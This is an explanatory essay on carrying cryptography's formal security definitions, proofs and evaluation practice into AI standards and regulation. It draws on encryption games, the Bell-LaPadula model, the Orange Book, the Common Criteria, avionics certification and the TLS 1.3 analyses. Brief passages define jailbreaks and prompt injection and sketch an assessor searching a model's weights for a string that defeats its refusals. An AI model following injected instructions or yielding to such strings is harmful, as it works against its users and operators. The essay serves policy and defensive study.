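# Using formal definitions of AI security properties in standards and regulation

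## What a formal definition, a standard and a legal requirement each do

A formal definition of a security property is a mathematical statement precise enough that a system either satisfies it or does not. Cryptographers have used such definitions since the early 1980s, and methods that grew out of them now protect ordinary web traffic. Laws on artificial intelligence (AI), such as the EU's AI Act, also contain security duties, but legislators write these in ordinary words. How far a formal definition can give those words a checkable meaning depends on what the definition contains and on how the legal duty becomes a requirement for an inspector to check.

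Suppose a law contains the sentence "the model shall be secure against attack", and two competent assessors apply it to the same chatbot. The first uses the customer web page to try a few hundred prompts that have tricked other chatbots, and passes the model because it refuses nearly all of them. The second gets the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from the maker, spends a week of computer time searching for a string of characters that breaks the refusals, finds one, and fails the model. Both results are consistent with the law, because it doesn't specify what the attacker may have or how long he may try. The assessors may also disagree about whether the filter in front of the model is part of "the model", whether a rude answer counts as a breach, and whether one success in ten thousand attempts is too many, since the law doesn't specify these either.

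### The four parts of a formal definition

To make the two assessors reach the same verdict, a definition has to fix the system (which object is under assessment, with what inputs and outputs), the threat model (the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and computing power), the breach condition (the event that counts as a failure) and the bound (how likely a breach may be). In *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography*, Rogaway (2004) advises describing the object first and measuring its quality separately. His example is a pseudorandom generator, a function that stretches a short random string into a longer one that should look random. A function that turns every 100-bit input into 200 zeros fits the description of the object, but it is useless as a generator. It fails the measure of quality because an attacker can tell it from a random source by checking whether a single output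 is all zeros.

Cryptographers often write the parts together as a security game, a contest with fixed rules in which the system is secure if no attacker within the threat model wins noticeably more often than chance or a stated bound. The classic game for encryption, which David Wu, in *Cryptographic Definitions*, sets out for his students at the University of Texas at Austin, runs roughly like this:

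1. A referee picks a secret key at random and tosses a coin, b, which comes up 0 or 1.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, m0 and m1, and hands both to the referee.
3. The referee encrypts m0 if b is 0 and m1 if b is 1, and returns the result.
4. The attacker announces a guess, b′.

The attacker's score is the "advantage":

Advantage = | Pr[b′ = 1 when b = 0] − Pr[b′ = 1 when b = 1] |

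An attacker who ignores the encrypted text answers 1 equally often in both cases and has an advantage of 0, while one who can always read it has an advantage of 1. If an attacker answers 1 in 49.5% of the rounds where b is 0 and in 50.5% of the rounds where b is 1, his advantage is 0.01. He guesses right 50.5% of the time, half a percentage point more often than a coin toss would, and Boneh and Shoup (2017) show in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* that the advantage is always twice this margin. Rogaway calls 0.9 a large advantage and 2^-40, about one in a trillion, a small one.

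The guessing game works as a definition of secrecy because the attacker chooses the messages, which real eavesdroppers rarely get to do. If the encrypted text revealed anything about the message, such as its first letter, the attacker could win by picking two messages that differ in that respect. The two messages must be the same length because length is the one thing ordinary encryption does not hide.

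Small changes to the threat model can change whether a scheme counts as secure. The one-time pad combines a message bit by bit with a random key of the same length. In this game, every attacker has an advantage of exactly 0 against it, however powerful his computer. In Wu's next game, the attacker may send as many pairs as he likes under one key, and his advantage against the pad is 1. He sends the same message as both m0 and m1 to learn what it looks like encrypted, then pairs it with a different message and checks whether the same encrypted text comes back. In a game that is harder still for a scheme to withstand, the attacker may also ask for decryptions, except of the texts that the referee has encrypted for him, because that would make winning trivial.

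A definition also has to limit the attacker's computing power, since an attacker with unlimited time can usually try every key. The traditional approach considers only attackers whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the key length n, and requires their advantage to be "negligible", meaning that for every power c it eventually drops below 1/n^c as n grows. An assessor with one product and one key length cannot apply this test, because it describes only what happens as keys get longer. Rogaway and Mihir Bellare popularised an alternative, concrete security, which reports a particular attacker's advantage as a number and leaves users to decide what level is acceptable. Boneh and Shoup suggest 10,000 computers running for 10 years as a rough ceiling for a determined and wealthy attacker. The concrete form is clearly more useful for regulation, but someone has to choose the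 numbers, because the mathematics does not determine them.

### Proof, assumptions, implementation and test

A definition alone is no evidence that any product is secure. According to Rogaway, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali changed cryptography in 1982 by doing three separate things. They defined what it means to keep a message private, gave an encryption scheme, and proved that the scheme met the definition. Their proof, like most since, was a reduction, which showed that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a problem that cryptographers already assume is hard.

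A security proof applies only where its assumptions hold. The most familiar kind of assumption is that some computation, such as factoring large integers, takes too long to be feasible. The opening lecture of Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan's MIT course, *Cryptography and Machine Learning* (2026), also lists the assumptions that the parties in a protocol do not all collude, that a physical device behaves as physics predicts, and that a trusted chip is trustworthy. It warns that such chips can have bugs and side channels, which leak information through, for example, timing or power use.

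The proof also concerns a design on paper. Rogaway points out that the usual mathematical model omits the time real computers take, the power they draw and the radiation they leak. The software may also differ from the design. Boneh and Shoup (2016), in the preface to an earlier draft of their textbook, warn that one programming or specification error can make even the most secure system completely insecure, and that no amount of unit testing (checking parts of a program separately) will find the vulnerability.

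A laboratory that plays the game many times instead of proving security can detect only large advantages. Distinguishing a 50.5% success rate from luck with reasonable confidence takes about 40,000 rounds. For an advantage of 2^-40, the same calculation gives about 2^82 rounds, which is too many to run. Even with enough rounds, the laboratory would have measured only one attacker, whereas the definition covers every attacker within the threat model. A test can refute a claim of security by finding an attack, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the claim is true.

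A formal definition can itself be wrong. Bellare and Rogaway published one for protocols that distribute session keys (the temporary keys for a single conversation), and soon afterwards Charles Rackoff found an example of a protocol that satisfied it but was unsafe for some uses. The definition had unnecessarily restricted the order of the attacker's moves, and Bellare and Rogaway removed the restriction. Rogaway argues that a definition is useful even without a proof, and gives authenticated encryption as an example. This kind of encryption, which protects a message against both reading and forgery, got its formal definition only around 2000. Shortly afterwards the US National Security Agency released its own authenticated encryption scheme. Rogaway broke it in less than a day, and another group also broke it right away. He credits the definition, because anyone who understood what the scheme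 had to achieve could see that it failed to do so.

### From law to test

In EU product law, the legislature states a duty in general terms. The European Commission then asks the European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) to write a standard with the technical detail. If the Commission accepts the standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard. A maker who follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the law it covers, though this presumption can be rebutted. Following the standard is voluntary, but a maker who does not follow it has to make its own case that the product complies, so most prefer the standard.

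A test method, one level below the standard, is a set of instructions for a laboratory on which inputs to try, how many times to try them, what to record and which result is a pass. Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets the standard or the law. The maker may do this itself for many products, but EU law often requires an outside organisation, called a "notified body", for riskier ones.

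A formal definition belongs most naturally in the standard, where a committee can specify what counts as "the model", what access the attacker has, which event is a breach and what rate of breaches is tolerable. Anything the standard omits has to be specified in the test method, or each assessor will have to use their own judgement.

Many documents from standards bodies have no place in this chain. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides one of the most detailed vocabularies for attacks on AI. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which is most of a threat model, but it describes its guidance as voluntary and without legal force. It also leaves the bound unspecified, recommending no acceptable level of risk because that level depends so much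 on the application.

Proposals for AI rules repeatedly use three terms from this field. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model produce output its policy forbids. Prompt injection hides instructions in data that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them against the wishes of its user or operator. Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect prompt injection" and use "prompt injection" more broadly. A guardrail is a filter or rule that blocks prompts, outputs or actions that a policy forbids.

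Rules also differ in what the maker must show. An outcome rule sets a property the product must have, for instance that an attacker with stated access succeeds in no more than a stated share of attempts. A process rule sets steps the maker must take, such as testing the model against jailbreaks before release and keeping the records. Assessors can agree quite easily on whether a company has kept its records, but a company can follow the whole process and still ship a model that the first serious attacker can break. Formal definitions apply mainly to outcome rules. They can also be used indirectly, through a design rule, where a standards body studies the proofs once and approves an encryption algorithm, and assessors then check only that the product uses the algorithm correctly.

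### The case for carrying the method over to AI

Goldwasser made the general argument most fully in her Strachey Lecture of March 2025 (University of Oxford, 2025). She described something like a recipe: define the task, model the adversary precisely, define what a secure solution would be, build one, and prove it secure under stated assumptions. She proposed the same recipe for machine learning, with "trustworthy" in place of "secure". She complained that even the most impressive papers in the field very rarely define what they are doing. She said she would have to write her own definition of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because it has been described only in words.

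She expects machine-learning researchers to reply that they did not build their systems with an adversary in mind. She answers that AI systems are now very attractive targets, so they will face adversaries anyway, and that a system that withstands any attacker within a given computing limit is safer than one designed against a particular attack. The adversary may also be an insider, such as the party that trains a model on other people's private data or the company that sells a finished model to a customer.

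The recipe can also end in a proof that nobody can meet the definition. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan consider such a proof useful because researchers then know to weaken the definition, weaken the adversary or look for new assumptions. A rule-maker would presumably want to know about the proof before making the definition a legal requirement.

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* that language models should have formal definitions of security, as cryptography does. Early ciphers rested on heuristic arguments and were considered secure until somebody broke them. There was no rigorous way to measure their security until formal definitions provided one. The paper proposes a security game for AI systems to serve the same purpose. Vaikuntanathan (2026), in the abstract of a July talk, likewise counts frameworks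 for reasoning about hazy ideas such as privacy and fairness among cryptography's lasting contributions.

The history is persuasive about encryption, where the goal turned out to fit into one security game, but it is weaker evidence about AI, as cryptographers recognize. In *Cryptography and AI*, Vaikuntanathan contrasts cryptography, which puts theory first and assumes an adversary, with AI, which is empirical, optimistic and pragmatic. He tells his colleagues to expect different models, goals and adversaries in AI.

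### The objection that "harm" has no agreed definition

The referee in the encryption game decides who won by comparing two bits, but a rule against harmful output has no such mechanical test. Villa and colleagues define a predicate (a yes-or-no function) that decides whether an answer is correct, useful and harmless, and they state that it "is not implementable". Even judging usefulness requires a person. For example, an assistant that answers "what is my next meeting?" with "the one after your current meeting" is correct but unhelpful. Villa and colleagues add that users, developers and regulators may each want a different predicate for harm, and that without regulation the developer's version prevails.

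Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan face a related difficulty in defining alignment. A formal version of "doing what humans want" would have to stay stable when a training process optimises hard against it and keep working as models become more capable.

Rogaway (2012) gives a partial answer in *Constructing Cryptographic Definitions*, arguing that people invent definitions rather than discover them. On that view, a legislature or standards committee could stipulate what "harm" means, as legislatures do for "toxic" or "drunk", and revise it later. This removes the need for universal agreement, but the assessor still has to apply the definition to an endless variety of text. If the rule leaves the decision to a panel of reviewers or another AI model, a different panel or model may reach a different verdict, much as the two assessors did.

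The other option is to define a narrower property. A program can check whether a model has printed a particular secret, or whether text in an incoming email changed the recipient of a payment. Differential privacy bounds how much one person's data can change the distribution of a computation's output, and its definition does not refer to harm. Such properties are much better suited to a clause that an assessor can check, though none of them determines whether a chatbot's answer about explosives is acceptable.

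## Formal methods in security evaluation and aviation certification

Around 1970 the US military wanted its computers to have a narrow security property: no user should learn anything from a document classified above his clearance. People with different clearances were starting to share the same computer. *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the Air Force pursued this property. In 1972 a panel of experts recommended that every access to data pass through a "reference monitor", a mechanism that checks each request, protects itself from tampering and is small enough to analyze completely. To define the rule the monitor would enforce, the Air Force turned to formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for specifying systems and proving properties of them, often with machine checking.

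### The Bell-LaPadula model

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, supplied the rule by giving "security" and "compromise" precise mathematical meanings. They worked at MITRE, a non-profit research company that advised the Air Force. Their model gives every file or other store of data (an "object") a label such as Secret, and every user or running program (a "subject") a clearance on the same scale. Labels can also carry categories, such as a particular weapons programme. One label dominates another if its rank is at least as high and it includes all the other's categories, so a Top Secret clearance without the right category doesn't open a Secret file that has it. With ≥ for "dominates", the two central rules are:

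Reading: level(subject) ≥ level(object)

Writing: level(object) ≥ level(subject)

People usually call these rules "no reading up" and "no writing down". The second is needed because even a trustworthy user may run untrustworthy software. Suppose an analyst with Top Secret clearance opens a war plan in a text editor in which the programmer has hidden malicious code (a "Trojan horse"). The editor runs with the analyst's clearance, so the reading rule lets it read the plan. Only the writing rule stops it from copying the plan into an unclassified file for the programmer to collect. A third rule requires each access to be listed in a table of permissions as well, so that colleagues with equal clearances can be kept from reading each other's files when they have no need to.

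In this model, a system state is secure if every access in progress obeys the three rules. The "Basic Security Theorem" states, roughly, that a system will always be in a secure state if it starts in one and every step leads from one secure state to another.

### What the Orange Book required

The Department of Defense published the *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, in August 1983 and reissued it as a military standard in December 1985. A centre inside the National Security Agency used it to rate commercial products. Products that failed were rated D. C1 and C2 required fairly ordinary controls, such as logins, file permissions and (at C2) audit records. From B1 upwards, a product had to label its data and enforce read and write rules like Bell and LaPadula's. B2 added a formal model of the policy, and B3 added a trusted core small enough to analyse.

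The top class, A1, added no features to B3. It asked for more evidence, and the maker had to:

1. write a formal model of the security policy, and prove that the model was consistent with its axioms and sufficient to support the policy;
2. write a formal top-level specification, a mathematical description of what the trusted core's functions do;
3. show that the specification agreed with the model, by formal proof where tools existed and by informal argument elsewhere;
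4. show informally that the actual hardware and software matched the specification;
5. search for covert channels (ways to leak data through side effects, such as whether a disk is full), using formal techniques.

The formal proof therefore covered only the design. A team still had to attack the finished product, which passed only if they found no design flaws and at most a few correctable flaws in the code. Drafts of the Orange Book had included a class A2 that required proof down to the source code, but the final version moved this idea to a speculative section on future systems. Researchers have since completed such proofs for small operating-system kernels. *Report on the NSF Workshop on Formal Methods for Security* (Chong, Guttman and colleagues, 2016) lists several, including seL4 and CertiKOS.

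Very few products reached A1. The yearly counts in Lipner's history add up to 76 completed evaluations between 1984 and 1998, four of them at A1. Some products were evaluated more than once, so fewer than four distinct products may have reached A1. The first was Honeywell's SCOMP, a secure minicomputer.

The cost of an A1 rating was mostly specialist labour, and it continued after certification because the vendor had to keep the model, specification and code consistent through every later version. Vendors had few customers from whom to recover the money. Digital Equipment cancelled the last high-security evaluation by a major vendor in 1990, for lack of a market. IBM had built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system for the PC in the mid-1980s, but gave it to a security consultancy rather than continue marketing it.

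Customers had reasons to avoid these systems. Companies didn't use clearances, so they had no use for the labels. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) criticised the Orange Book for concentrating on secrecy and giving too little attention to data integrity and networks. Even for military email, the Naval Research Laboratory found a system based on the Bell-LaPadula model almost unusable. Designers could make such systems workable by exempting certain "trusted" programs from the rule on writing, but the theorem then no longer covered those programs.

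The formal model didn't settle what the English text around it meant, either. Class C2 required access controls on "named objects", and vendors and evaluators argued over whether this included the channels that running programs use to exchange messages. Their online forum for questions about the criteria collected more than 2,500 entries. Lipner explains that the people who drafted the Orange Book had worked together for years and shared an understanding of its terms, but other people did the evaluations.

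### System Z

The model itself had a worse problem. *Reasoning About Security Models* (McLean, 1987) describes an imaginary computer, System Z, that starts in a secure state and can do only one thing. When any user asks for any kind of access to any file, System Z lowers all users and files to the lowest security level, enters the permission in the table, and grants the access.

All labels are now equal, so the access breaks neither the rule on reading nor the rule on writing, and the table permits it. The new state is secure by the model's definition, as was every state before it, and System Z satisfies the Basic Security Theorem. Yet the system protects nothing, because a clerk with no clearance can get the war plan by asking for it.

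The definition fails because it covers only individual states, not how the labels in them were set. The theorem can't reveal this flaw because it is only an induction, showing that a property stays true if it is true at the start and every step preserves it. McLean had shown earlier that the same theorem holds for systems that let users read up or write down. The proof would work equally well if a "secure" state were defined as one in which everybody can read everything. He also points out that System Z disproves the Orange Book's claim that the rule on writing was enough to stop Trojan horses.

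McLean tried to repair the model by allowing a label to change only if nothing else changes in the same step and no access in progress would break the rules afterwards. System Z fails these conditions. But he admitted that his version can leak too, for example when somebody raises a user's clearance while the user has no files open. He suspected that there may be no single concept of security, and that researchers should define it separately for each application. Almost thirty years later, Chong and colleagues similarly concluded that no one set of guarantees is right for all computer systems.

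### Bell's reply

Bell (1988), in *Concerning "Modeling" of Computer Security*, accepts that System Z meets the definition but denies that this is a fault. He argues that scientific models leave things out on purpose, as Newton's left out nuclear forces. He and LaPadula had defined "security" in three parts and had noted at the time that the everyday idea contains more. Anyone who wants to exclude System Z can add the principle of "tranquility", under which the labels on files don't change. Others had already made this defence, and McLean had answered that the 1976 statement of the model doesn't contain the principle and that one of its example rules breaks it. Bell replies that the 1973 report did include it.

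Bell's better argument is an example where System Z's rule would be useful. Soldiers on forward observation carry a computer that must destroy its secrets if capture is imminent. It overwrites every file and then relabels the empty files as unclassified. In the model, the overwriting looks like ordinary writing, and the only unusual step is the mass relabelling. A definition that forbade this step would rule out a sensible product. Bell imagines a modeller who finds the rule in a design and asks the designer, "Is that what you meant?"

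McLean and Bell agree on the mathematics but disagree about what one may conclude from it. McLean's position is safer for a regulator, because a buyer who reads that a product has a proof of security takes "security" in its everyday sense and has no modeller at hand to ask the designer what she meant. Bell's own example depends on a person noticing that the rule looks strange. An evaluator would very likely have noticed the strange rule in System Z too, but the proof would not have helped him, since it shows only that the system meets the chosen definition of security.

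A definition that does catch System Z was already in print. In *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982), Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced noninterference, the property that data of one class cannot affect a protected output or action. It ignores labels on files and considers only what goes into the system and what comes out. Take the full history of commands, delete every command that came from users with high clearances, and run the system again. The system passes if users with low clearances see exactly the same thing both times:

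output(low user, full history) = output(low user, history without high users' commands)

Suppose a general types the war plan into System Z and the clerk then asks for the file. The clerk sees the plan in the full run but an empty file in the run without the general's input, so System Z fails. The definition is strict enough to fail some harmless systems. If the general sends an encrypted message over a line the clerk can watch, the clerk sees something he otherwise wouldn't have seen, although he learns nothing about its contents. Real systems therefore need a list of permitted exceptions, which somebody has to choose. Researchers now apply the same idea to AI agents, with untrusted text as the input that must have no effect.

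### The Common Criteria

European countries had their own evaluation schemes, so vendors had to go through evaluation twice. At the end of the 1990s the Common Criteria, an international standard, replaced both the Orange Book and its European counterpart. It separates a product's security properties from the rigor of its evaluation, which the Orange Book had tied together. The vendor states the properties in a "security target", often following a "protection profile" that a government or an industry group has written for that type of product. The evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7, determines only how closely the evaluator examines the product against the target.

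A product can earn a high assurance level for a modest security claim. Microsoft's Windows 2000 reached EAL4 in 2002 against a protection profile that assumed well-behaved users and only casual attempts to break in. These assumptions are a poor fit for computers connected to the internet.

The top levels of the scale require mathematics. In version 3.1 of the standard, EAL5 requires a "semiformal" description of the design, in a restricted notation with defined meanings, such as state diagrams. EAL6 adds a formal model of the security policy, with a proof that the product cannot reach an insecure state. EAL7 adds a formal specification of the product's functions and a formal high-level design, with a proof that the two correspond. Even at EAL7, the argument linking the design to the code is informal, as it was at A1. The EAL6 proof has the same form as the Basic Security Theorem, so its value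 depends on how the vendor's model defines a secure state.

There are hundreds of certificates at EAL5 and EAL6, most of them for smart cards and the chips inside them. These products are small and sell in very large numbers to banks and governments that require the certificate. There are only a handful of certificates at EAL7. Several are for data diodes, which let data pass between two networks in one direction only, and this is among the easiest security properties to state.

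Evaluation at the lower levels has a poor record. According to Lipner, security researchers began demonstrating flaws in commercial products in the late 1990s, and evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. *How Certification Systems Fail* (2012) describes how a thief could tap a PIN terminal, advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation, by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paper clip onto a wire. The member countries eventually decided that examining design documents in detail brought no benefit, and moved towards narrow lists of security features with a test for each. In 2014 the US scheme announced that broad evaluation of operating systems, which had been the Orange Book's main focus, wasn't worth its cost. Most of these evaluations involved no proof, so their failure is evidence against reviewing paperwork but not much evidence for or against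 formal methods.

### Proof in place of tests on aircraft

Aviation authorities have gone further than security agencies in accepting proof as a substitute for testing. Their main standard for airborne software is DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011. It has no threat model because it deals with mistakes rather than attackers. Software gets a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. Developers turn the requirements for the aircraft system into high-level software requirements, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from, then into source code and the executable program. They check each stage against the one before and test the program against both sets of software requirements. For level A, they must also measure how thoroughly the tests exercise the code and show that each condition in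 a decision can change the outcome on its own.

DO-333, the formal methods supplement, lets an applicant meet many of these objectives by proof. In return the applicant has to justify several things:

- The notation has a mathematically defined syntax and meaning, and a formal statement faithfully represents any ordinary-language requirement it replaces.
- The method is sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it may be false.
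- Every assumption in the analysis is written down and is reasonable.
- A property proved about the source code also holds for the executable, since a compiler can introduce errors.
- The requirements are complete and the code contains nothing extra. Measurements of test coverage normally help to reveal such gaps, and a proof that replaces the tests removes those measurements.

Tests on the real hardware are still mandatory, because a proof about a program can't show that the processor, memory and sensors behave as the program requires.

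Before the supplement existed, Airbus had already replaced unit testing with "unit proof" for some of the most critical software on the A380. To test a function that limits a steering command to between −30 and 30 degrees, an engineer might try −31, −30, 0, 30 and 31. For unit proof, the engineer instead writes a precondition (what the function may assume about its input) and a postcondition (what must be true when it finishes). Caveat, a tool from the French atomic energy commission, works backwards through the C code to find which inputs guarantee the postcondition, then tries to prove that the precondition allows no others. If it succeeds, the result covers every permitted input. If it cannot complete the proof, an engineer has to do so by hand or find out what is wrong with the code or the requirement. Airbus still tested how the functions worked together and how the software ran on its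 computer.

As with System Z, a function here can satisfy its formal definition and still be unsafe. If the postcondition requires only that the output lie between −30 and 30, a function that always returns 0 satisfies it but leaves the pilot unable to steer. The engineer must also require that the output equal the input when the input is within the limits. Testing an input of 10 would have revealed the mistake, which is a good reason to keep some tests even where a proof covers every case.

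| | Orange Book, class A1 | Common Criteria, EAL7 | DO-178C with DO-333 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the property | The Defense Department set the policy, and the vendor modelled it | The vendor, often following a protection profile | The developer, from the requirements for the aircraft system |
| Who checks the proof | Evaluators from the government and its research centres | A licensed laboratory, under a national certification body | A tool and the applicant's own verification staff, with audits by the aviation authority |
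| What is still tested | Security functions, agreement of the code with the specification, resistance to attack | The vendor's full set of tests, which the evaluator repeats, and resistance to skilled attackers | The software on its real hardware, and everything without a proof |

Aviation certification leaves the most to the applicant, who writes the property and does most of the checking. This works partly because each property is small. An engineer who specifies a function of a few dozen lines knows what the rest of the program expects from it, and tests on the aircraft's computer may reveal a mistake in the specification. In contrast, a security property for an operating system has to hold for every program anyone may run on it, including programs an attacker writes after the evaluation. Penetration testers can try only some of these, so a mistake in the definition is much more likely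 to go unnoticed until an attacker finds it.

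## Security proofs in cryptographic standards

Transport Layer Security (TLS) 1.3, which encrypts traffic between browsers and websites, is the best-known security standard that researchers searched for mistakes before its publication. Netscape released its ancestor, SSL, in 1995, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the volunteer body that writes most Internet standards, soon took over the protocol. For years, designers usually responded to a published attack by repairing the protocol or patching its next version, but from 2011 practical attacks came too fast for this approach. When the IETF's TLS working group began version 1.3 in spring 2014, it invited academics to analyse the drafts while it could still change them. *It Takes a Village* (Basin, Foster and colleagues, 2025), a survey of formal methods in network protocols, counts 28 drafts. The IETF published the final text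 in August 2018.

### Symbolic and computational models

TLS begins each connection with a handshake, an exchange of messages in which the browser (the "client") and the server agree on secret keys and the server proves its identity. Researchers modelled the handshake in two ways.

A symbolic model assumes that encryption is perfect, so nobody can read or alter an encrypted message without the key. The attacker controls the network and can read, delete, replay and modify messages sent over it. Tamarin, a program for this kind of analysis, takes a description of the protocol, the attacker and the desired property. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) explains that the analysis is meant to produce either a proof that the property holds for any number of participants or an attack that violates it.

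A computational model is closer to the security games for encryption. Messages are strings of bits, the attacker is an algorithm with limited running time, and attacks succeed with some probability. According to *LURK-T* (2025), cryptographers generally write proofs in this model by hand. The tool CryptoVerif produces them by machine. Basin and colleagues credit a team that used it to model draft 18 of TLS 1.3 with the first machine-checked cryptographic proof for the protocol.

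Symbolic models miss any weakness in the encryption itself. *Inductive Analysis of the Internet Protocol TLS* (Paulson, 2019), a reissue of work from the late 1990s, proved all the obvious security goals for a much simplified version of the original TLS. Paulson assumed perfect encryption because he considered providing it the cryptographers' job. In 2011 the BEAST attack decrypted login cookies sent over TLS 1.0 by exploiting how the protocol chained encrypted blocks together, which his model left out. Paulson also warned that some theorems are true only because somebody has misstated a precondition, and he knew no remedy except constant vigilance.

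### The flaw in draft 10

After a full handshake, a TLS 1.3 client and server can store a shared secret, called a pre-shared key, and use it to resume the connection later without certificates. The working group also wanted servers to be able to request the client's certificate during a connection, for example when a user opens a restricted page.

Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, proved with Tamarin that draft 10 as written met its main goals in every combination of handshakes. They then added the planned client certificates to the model, and Tamarin found an attack. Scott (2015), in *Revision 10*, reported it to the working group's mailing list on 31 October 2015. Suppose Alice visits a website run by Charlie, who wants to pass himself off as Alice on Bob's server:

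1. Alice connects to Charlie, and Charlie connects to Bob. Each pair stores a pre-shared key.
2. Alice resumes her connection and sends a fresh random number. Charlie copies it into his own resumption with Bob, and copies Bob's random number back to Alice.
3. Charlie asks Bob for something that only an identified client may have. Bob requests a certificate and a signature, and Charlie passes the request on to Alice.
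4. Alice signs a hash (a short fingerprint) of the messages in her handshake. Charlie's handshake with Bob has the same fingerprint, so her signature is valid there too, and Bob accepts Charlie as Alice.

The two connections used different keys, but the fingerprint didn't reflect this because it left out the "Finished" messages, the checksums at the end of the handshake. Those were the only messages that depended on the keys. Draft 11 added them to what the client signs, so a signature made for one connection is no longer valid for another. Somebody had already proposed this change, but the working group had not known that security depended on it.

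No deployed product was vulnerable to this attack, because the flaw arose from combining draft 10 with a feature still under discussion. Testing finished products would have found the flaw only years later, if at all.

### Properties outside the list

The TLS 1.3 drafts listed eight properties that the handshake should have, such as secrecy of the session keys. *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3* (Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, 2017) modelled draft 21 and covered six of them. It left out protection of the parties' identities and protection against "downgrade", where an attacker forces both sides to use an older version or weaker encryption. Writing the model and guiding the proofs took about three months. Some proofs needed 100 gigabytes of memory, and one that the Tamarin prover generated automatically was almost a million lines long.

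The six properties largely held, but the analysis also found a problem they did not cover. A server may ask for a client's certificate, reject it and carry on without telling the client. If the server stores data from identified clients in a secure database and everything else in an insecure log, a client that believes its certificate was accepted may send confidential data that ends up in the log. In a message about draft 18, Cremers, Horvat and colleagues had asked the working group to ensure that both sides agree on whether the client is identified. The group declined to change the protocol, and the published standard instead warns developers to handle the matter in their applications.

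In 2019 Nir Drucker and Shay Gueron found that the proofs for the finished standard had implicitly excluded a case that allows an attack. When two machines share a manually installed key, an attacker can reflect one machine's messages back to it, so that it connects to itself but treats the connection as one to the other machine.

### The gap between prose and formal model

The official text of TLS 1.3 is English prose with some diagrams and data formats. A formal model is a researcher's interpretation of that text, and interpretations can differ. Basin and colleagues give an example from TCP, the protocol that delivers most Internet data in order. In the 1981 standard, a diagram and a worked example showed different replies to a connection request. The IETF did not correct the diagram until 1989, and in the meantime implementers followed the example.

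Most of the effort in one formal analysis of the 5G mobile standard went into understanding the documents, which took several person-months even with help from specialists. Writing the model then took relatively little time. The analysis found an error that could have led a network to bill one customer for another's usage, and the standards body fixed it. A flaw that can reveal a user's identity remains because it has no easy fix in the current design.

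A claim of proof made in prose can also be wrong. The original paper on Chord, a method for finding data in a network without a central server, listed "provable correctness" as a distinguishing feature. A researcher wrote a simple formal model of Chord, checked it by machine, and found that each of the seven properties that the Chord papers described as always true could fail. A corrected version with an actual proof came later.

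Prose suits standards committees because members have to agree on a text they can all read, and vendors want room to implement the standard differently. Basin and colleagues reply that a formal specification can leave just as many details open while making clear which ones. They concede that formal-methods tools need expert users and give little support for security properties, some of which involve comparing several runs of a protocol or reasoning about unknown attackers.

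One solution is to publish how the formal model corresponds to the standard's text. For TLS 1.3, Cremers and colleagues set the draft and their model side by side on a website, with notes on how they modeled each passage and what they omitted. A regulator who accepts a proof as evidence should probably require something similar, because otherwise nobody outside the team can tell whether the proof concerns the product's standard or a simplified version of it. The regulator would also have to decide whether the prose or the formal text prevails when they disagree. Most of the people who approve the standard will be unable to read the formal text, but if the prose prevails, a proof about the formal text may not apply to a compliant product.

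A formal specification can also be used to generate tests. For QUIC, a newer protocol intended to replace TLS and TCP together, researchers wrote formal rules for the messages allowed. A program then generated random messages that followed these rules and checked how real products responded. The tests exposed many errors in the products and some in the draft standard, including a vulnerability to denial-of-service attacks.

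Such tests cover only what the model describes. In *A Formal TLS Handshake Model in LNT*, Bozic, Marsso and colleagues (2018) generated tests from a model of the TLS 1.3 draft. They had no product that supported the new version, so they ran the tests on OpenSSL 1.0.1e, a widely used TLS 1.2 library. It passed one test by breaking off the connection when a client started a second handshake at the wrong moment. As originally released, the same version of OpenSSL contained Heartbleed, a bug that let anyone read parts of a server's memory.

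### The IETF's arrangements for formal review

TLS 1.3 is still being extended, and any extension could invalidate the existing proofs. The working group therefore set up a Formal Analysis Triage Team (FATT), a panel of experts who advise whether a change needs new analysis. According to the IETF's *TLS FATT* slides, the panel can recommend no analysis, an update to a pen-and-paper proof, or a new model in a particular tool. The panel deliberates in private and reviews the change again shortly before the group approves the text. According to the TLS Working Group's *tls-fatt* page, the working group does not have to follow the advice, and if the panel takes too long, work continues without it.

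Members have criticised the arrangement from the start. Salz (2024), in *FATT Process*, complained that the chairs had published the panel without acknowledging members' comments on the proposal, and that nobody could attribute feedback to a particular expert. He wanted the group to start over. He also asked how it would persuade people to do the analyses, and how long it would delay a feature while waiting for an analysis.

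In February 2026 the dispute turned to ML-KEM, an encryption algorithm designed to withstand quantum computers. A draft proposed using it in TLS on its own rather than in a hybrid with an older method. Joseph Salowey said on behalf of the chairs that they hadn't consulted the panel because the draft changed only an algorithm, not the protocol, and admitted they should have announced this. Kobeissi (2026) asked what use the review was if the group checked for security consequences only after adopting a draft.

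Sardar (2026), in *Extensions to TLS FATT Process*, a proposal with no official standing, argues that a formal analysis could help settle the dispute. An attacker has to break both methods to defeat a hybrid but only ML-KEM to defeat ML-KEM alone, though the chairs could reply that no protocol model can determine how likely ML-KEM is to fail. Sardar's request that every major extension include a threat model and security goals in plain words is more persuasive, because without them an analyst has to guess what to prove. Rules for AI products could adopt the same requirement even where no proof is possible.

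### NIST's post-quantum targets

ML-KEM came out of a public competition that NIST opened in December 2016. NIST asked for algorithms that would resist quantum computers and named a formal security definition for each kind of algorithm.

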